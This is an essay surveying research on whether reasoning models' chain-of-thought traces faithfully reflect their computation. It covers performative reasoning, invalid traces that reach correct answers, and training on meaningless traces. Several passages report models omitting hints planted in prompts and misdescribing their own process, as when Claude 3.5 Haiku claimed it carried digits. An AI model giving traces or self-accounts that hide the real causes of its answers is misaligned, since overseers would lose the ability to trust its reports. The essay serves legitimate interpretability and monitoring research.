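Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond is a harder subset of the GPQA science questions. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

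- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the answer from the activations up to that point.
- In forced answering, the researchers cut the trace and made the model answer at once.
- A reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question and the partial trace. It named the answer the model had committed to, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering did well from the start of the trace, while the reader did much worse. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the best probes averaged 88% accuracy across all positions in the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

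The researchers summarised this with a performativity rate, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the reader's accuracy curves:

| Target model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A high rate means the reader was catching up with something the probe could already detect. The rate doesn't measure the size of the gap, since a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would give a rate of zero. Forced answering gave the same pattern as the probe.

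In one MMLU question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. The gap between probe and reader seems to depend on how hard a question is for the particular model. On the same MMLU questions, smaller models distilled from R1 had a narrower gap, especially early on.

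Stopping early gives more direct evidence that much of the text was unnecessary. Ending R1's traces as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy.

The reader's lag is harder to interpret. The "N/A" option discouraged the reader from working out the answer itself, and on recall questions a capable reader could probably have predicted R1's answer from the question alone. The lag therefore shows only how late the text reveals the answer.

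Some of the deliberation also looks genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Backtracking, sudden realisations and similar shifts occurred 0.020 times per step in these traces, compared with 0.045 in the others. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option, then switched to another when the trace reached a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, so stopping at 90% would have given the wrong answer.

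### Derivations that a program can check

A trace can also look like a derivation of the answer without being one. People usually have to judge this by hand, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems whose structure is known exactly. The problems come from iGSM, a generator that records which quantities each calculation needs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

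In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 21 manatees, 3 more than the number of ilea per manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Each manatee therefore has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23, and each marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which is 14 modulo 23.

A program checks that each name in a trace is defined before it is used, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct and that the trace ends with the quantity to be found. A trace containing "21 × 16 = 15" fails. So does one that uses the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands, even though both are 21.

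The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and then tested them on longer problems. For each length they used 4,096 problems:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces with no error visible in the text itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
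| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The errors in the last column can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. At 23 operations, 377 traces with correct answers looked correct but used a wrong quantity somewhere. In 234 of these, the error did not change the value, as with the manatees and glands. In 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error, and most of the rest reached the right answer by coincidence. All of this is more likely modulo 23 than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and zeros are common.

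A reader who followed one of these 377 traces to the end would reach the model's answer, so the trace would count as a good explanation under a prediction test. Puduppully and colleagues point out that they measured whether a trace was a valid derivation, not whether it recorded what the model did. If the model used the number of manatees by mistake, a trace showing that mistake would accurately record what the model did, even though the derivation is invalid.

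Puduppully and colleagues also tested an earlier inference that models trained on iGSM plan ahead. Previous researchers had based this on the models usually calculating only the quantities they need, but the training traces had the same property. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its own traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. The original model also included more unnecessary steps when the question changed to a different quantity in the same problem, and nearly all of these steps led towards the quantity in the old question.

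### Training on traces with the meaning removed

If a model can answer correctly after an invalid derivation, perhaps it doesn't need valid ones to learn from. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The correct traces were logs of A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

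where $g(n)$ is the distance from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. A program can replay such a log and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or closes the same cell twice.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For the swapped version, they gave each maze another maze's search log but kept its own correct path as the answer. Each model in this table was tested on the kind of maze it had trained on:

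| Training text | Mazes without loops: correct paths | Valid traces among these | Mazes with random walls: correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

Swapped traces worked far better than no traces and at least as well as correct ones. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

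They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is a rare case in which a program could measure drift exactly. Drift doesn't always happen, though. The equivalent model for mazes without loops improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces remained 97% to 98% valid.

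Swapped traces didn't help on iGSM. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on those, on traces with the opening sentences scrambled into a single block of tokens, and on no traces at all:

| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
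| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No traces | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The model trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than the one trained without traces. Its overall score of 81.7% is high only because most of the problems were short. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the content of the trace matters more for long iGSM problems than for the harder mazes because the iGSM problems require more steps in sequence.

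The scrambled traces are a clearer example of useful text that people can't read. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, no trace passed the checker, but accuracy at 15 operations was three times as high as without traces. The scrambled block still contains the right names and numbers, and the later sentences are intact. A reader could copy the answer from the last line even if they couldn't reconstruct the early steps.

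Both studies varied the training text and observed what the models wrote. They show that training can produce accurate models with meaningless traces. It is unclear whether those models use the meaningless text as working space or benefited from it only during training. The same uncertainty applies to the illegible passages in some larger models' traces.

### How people rated DeepSeek-R1's traces

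Traces from a large reasoning model can be useful for training even when people find them hard to follow. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text for questions such as which other employer a man worked for during his time at a certain university. The four kinds were R1's own traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, GPT-4o-mini's after-the-fact explanations, and short correct traces built by a rule-based program.

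They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the rule-built traces generally gave the lowest. They also recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, who rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5:

| Rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
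| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped show why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, though values like 3.48 look more like averages. The differences between R1's traces and the rule-built ones were statistically significant on every scale.

Participants found R1's traces tiring but rated their clarity slightly above the midpoint, so calling them "unreadable" would be too strong. Length may explain much of the difference between R1's traces and the rule-built ones, since R1's were verbose and the rule-built ones only had to name a time relation and quote the relevant fact. Participants also saw the answer instead of having to predict it. In the 2020 study of leakage-adjusted scores, people's ratings had no clear relationship with how much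 an explanation helped a reader, so these ratings can't replace a prediction test.

In the third row, the texts that participants found most helpful for understanding the model's conclusion came from a program and contained no record of any model's reasoning, so participants were rating plausibility.

### Changing the trace and blocking its influence

Reader tests leave the target model unchanged. In an intervention, researchers change something in the trace or the network and measure the effect on the answer. Sullivan and Koller did this by giving models traces from a different question.

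*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) uses a simple design that also exposes a flaw in many such tests. The researchers took correct worked solutions and replaced only the final line, so the pen question might end "48 less 9 is 39. The answer is 41." They gave the result to a model and compared its answers with what it did when it had only the question, or the steps with no answer line. The main test had 500 trials:

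| What the model received | Gave the correct answer | Gave the planted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6% | – |
| Question and steps, no answer line | 58% | – |
| Question, correct steps and wrong answer line | 28% | 63% |

The steps were clearly useful, because they raised accuracy from 6% to 58%. But when the steps led to a different answer from the one on the answer line, the model usually gave the one on the line. If a researcher corrupts a step but leaves "The answer is 39" in place, the model will probably still answer 39, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it can't use the steps. Tests that corrupt steps should remove the answer line first.

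Models don't always follow a planted answer. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), a model kept most of its gain from reading a rationale after the researchers deleted every sentence that stated the answer. When they swapped answer cues elsewhere in the text, the model followed the wrong cue only about 6% to 8% of the time.

Corruption tests have other weaknesses. As with the deletions from R1's illegible traces, the model could change its answer because the edited text is unnatural. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the model may be able to reach it another way. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, a model that has memorised the fact will still answer 12, whether or not it originally used that step.

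*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a demanding standard for showing that the visible text is what matters. Changing a relevant step should change the answer systematically, the same amount of extra computation without the content should not help as much, and the model should not settle on an answer before the text reaches it. R1's traces for easy MMLU questions often fail the last condition. Valid traces on iGSM meet the second condition fairly well, since swapped traces of similar length gave no benefit.

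Researchers can also block a route inside the network by setting selected attention scores to $-\infty$, so that one token can't draw on another directly. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) did this with a model whose intermediate steps are vectors rather than words. Accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer token couldn't attend to those steps or the markers around them, so the model depended on this part of its working even though people couldn't read it.

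Blocking the flow of information from the question to the answer is harder. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, explains that the tokens between the question and the answer have already absorbed information from the question, so the answer token can get it from them even when it can't attend to the question directly. In a reasoning model, every token of the trace could pass on information this way. Markovian training prevents this by hiding the question, but that also changes the task.

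### Omission or unfaithfulness?

Researchers disagree about what such results mean for traces as explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace is insufficient as an explanation unless someone verifies it separately. They set out four criteria for a faithful trace:

- Causal relevance: changing a step should be able to change the conclusion.
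- Causal dependence: the conclusion should actually depend on the reasoning given.
- Completeness: the trace should disclose every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the steps should be good reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, because a model can itself reason badly.

Some of the evidence comes from tests in which the prompt contains a hint. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Other evidence comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits.

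Barez and colleagues think the problem has practical consequences. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labeled 21.7% of the papers as relying on traces being faithful for their methods or safety arguments. Among medical papers, it labeled 14 out of 35 this way.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace can omit a hint and still reflect the model's reasoning, since any short account of a large computation must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, finding that when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of traces failed to mention it. They then applied other tests to those traces.

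One test replaced the whole trace with "..." and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. Another test trained the model to forget individual steps, and it works only where the model gives the same answer without a trace. At least half of the eligible traces from one Llama model contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Because the model could already reach the same answer without a trace, this test shows that it relied on the knowledge in a step, but not that it needed to write the step down.

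They also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of samples that followed the hint and $c$ the number that mentioned it. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with $k$ as a sign of incompleteness, but the formula makes it rise whenever some samples mention the hint. If every trace had a 13% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the result with 16 samples would be 0.89. Someone who reads a single trace would still usually miss the cause.

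Their best evidence is a mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, $z_h$ the trace written for it, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, z) - p_h(x, z)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, z_h) - p_h(x, z)\big]$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in the model's output when we add the hint but keep the old trace. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change when we leave the hint out of the question but substitute the trace the model wrote under its influence. Suppose a hint suggests 57 for the pen question. The model gives 57 a probability of 0.02 with the original question and trace, 0.10 with the hint and the old trace, and 0.60 with the original question and the new trace. The NDE is then 0.08 and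 the NIE is 0.58.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. But when the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, and Qwen3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely. A positive indirect effect doesn't show which part of the trace caused it. If the new trace ends "The answer is 57", the model may only be repeating that line.

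Detecting whether a trace mentions a hint is another weak point. The judge model's labels matched the researchers' 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and recall 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that traces can be useful for monitoring and may carry essential computation on hard tasks. The mediation results support the claim that a trace can influence the answer without mentioning the hint, while the low rates of acknowledgement are evidence that traces often leave out a decisive cause. In the addition example, the model's description was wrong as well as incomplete, but it was an explanation given afterwards,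 not a trace.

Whether a trace that omits a decisive cause still explains the answer depends on what the reader needs it for. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor favours 57, and the model writes "48, and 9 more is 57" and answers 57. The trace may well have helped produce that answer, and a reader can predict 57 from it. But the reader would also expect 57 if the professor's remark were removed, when the model would then answer 39.
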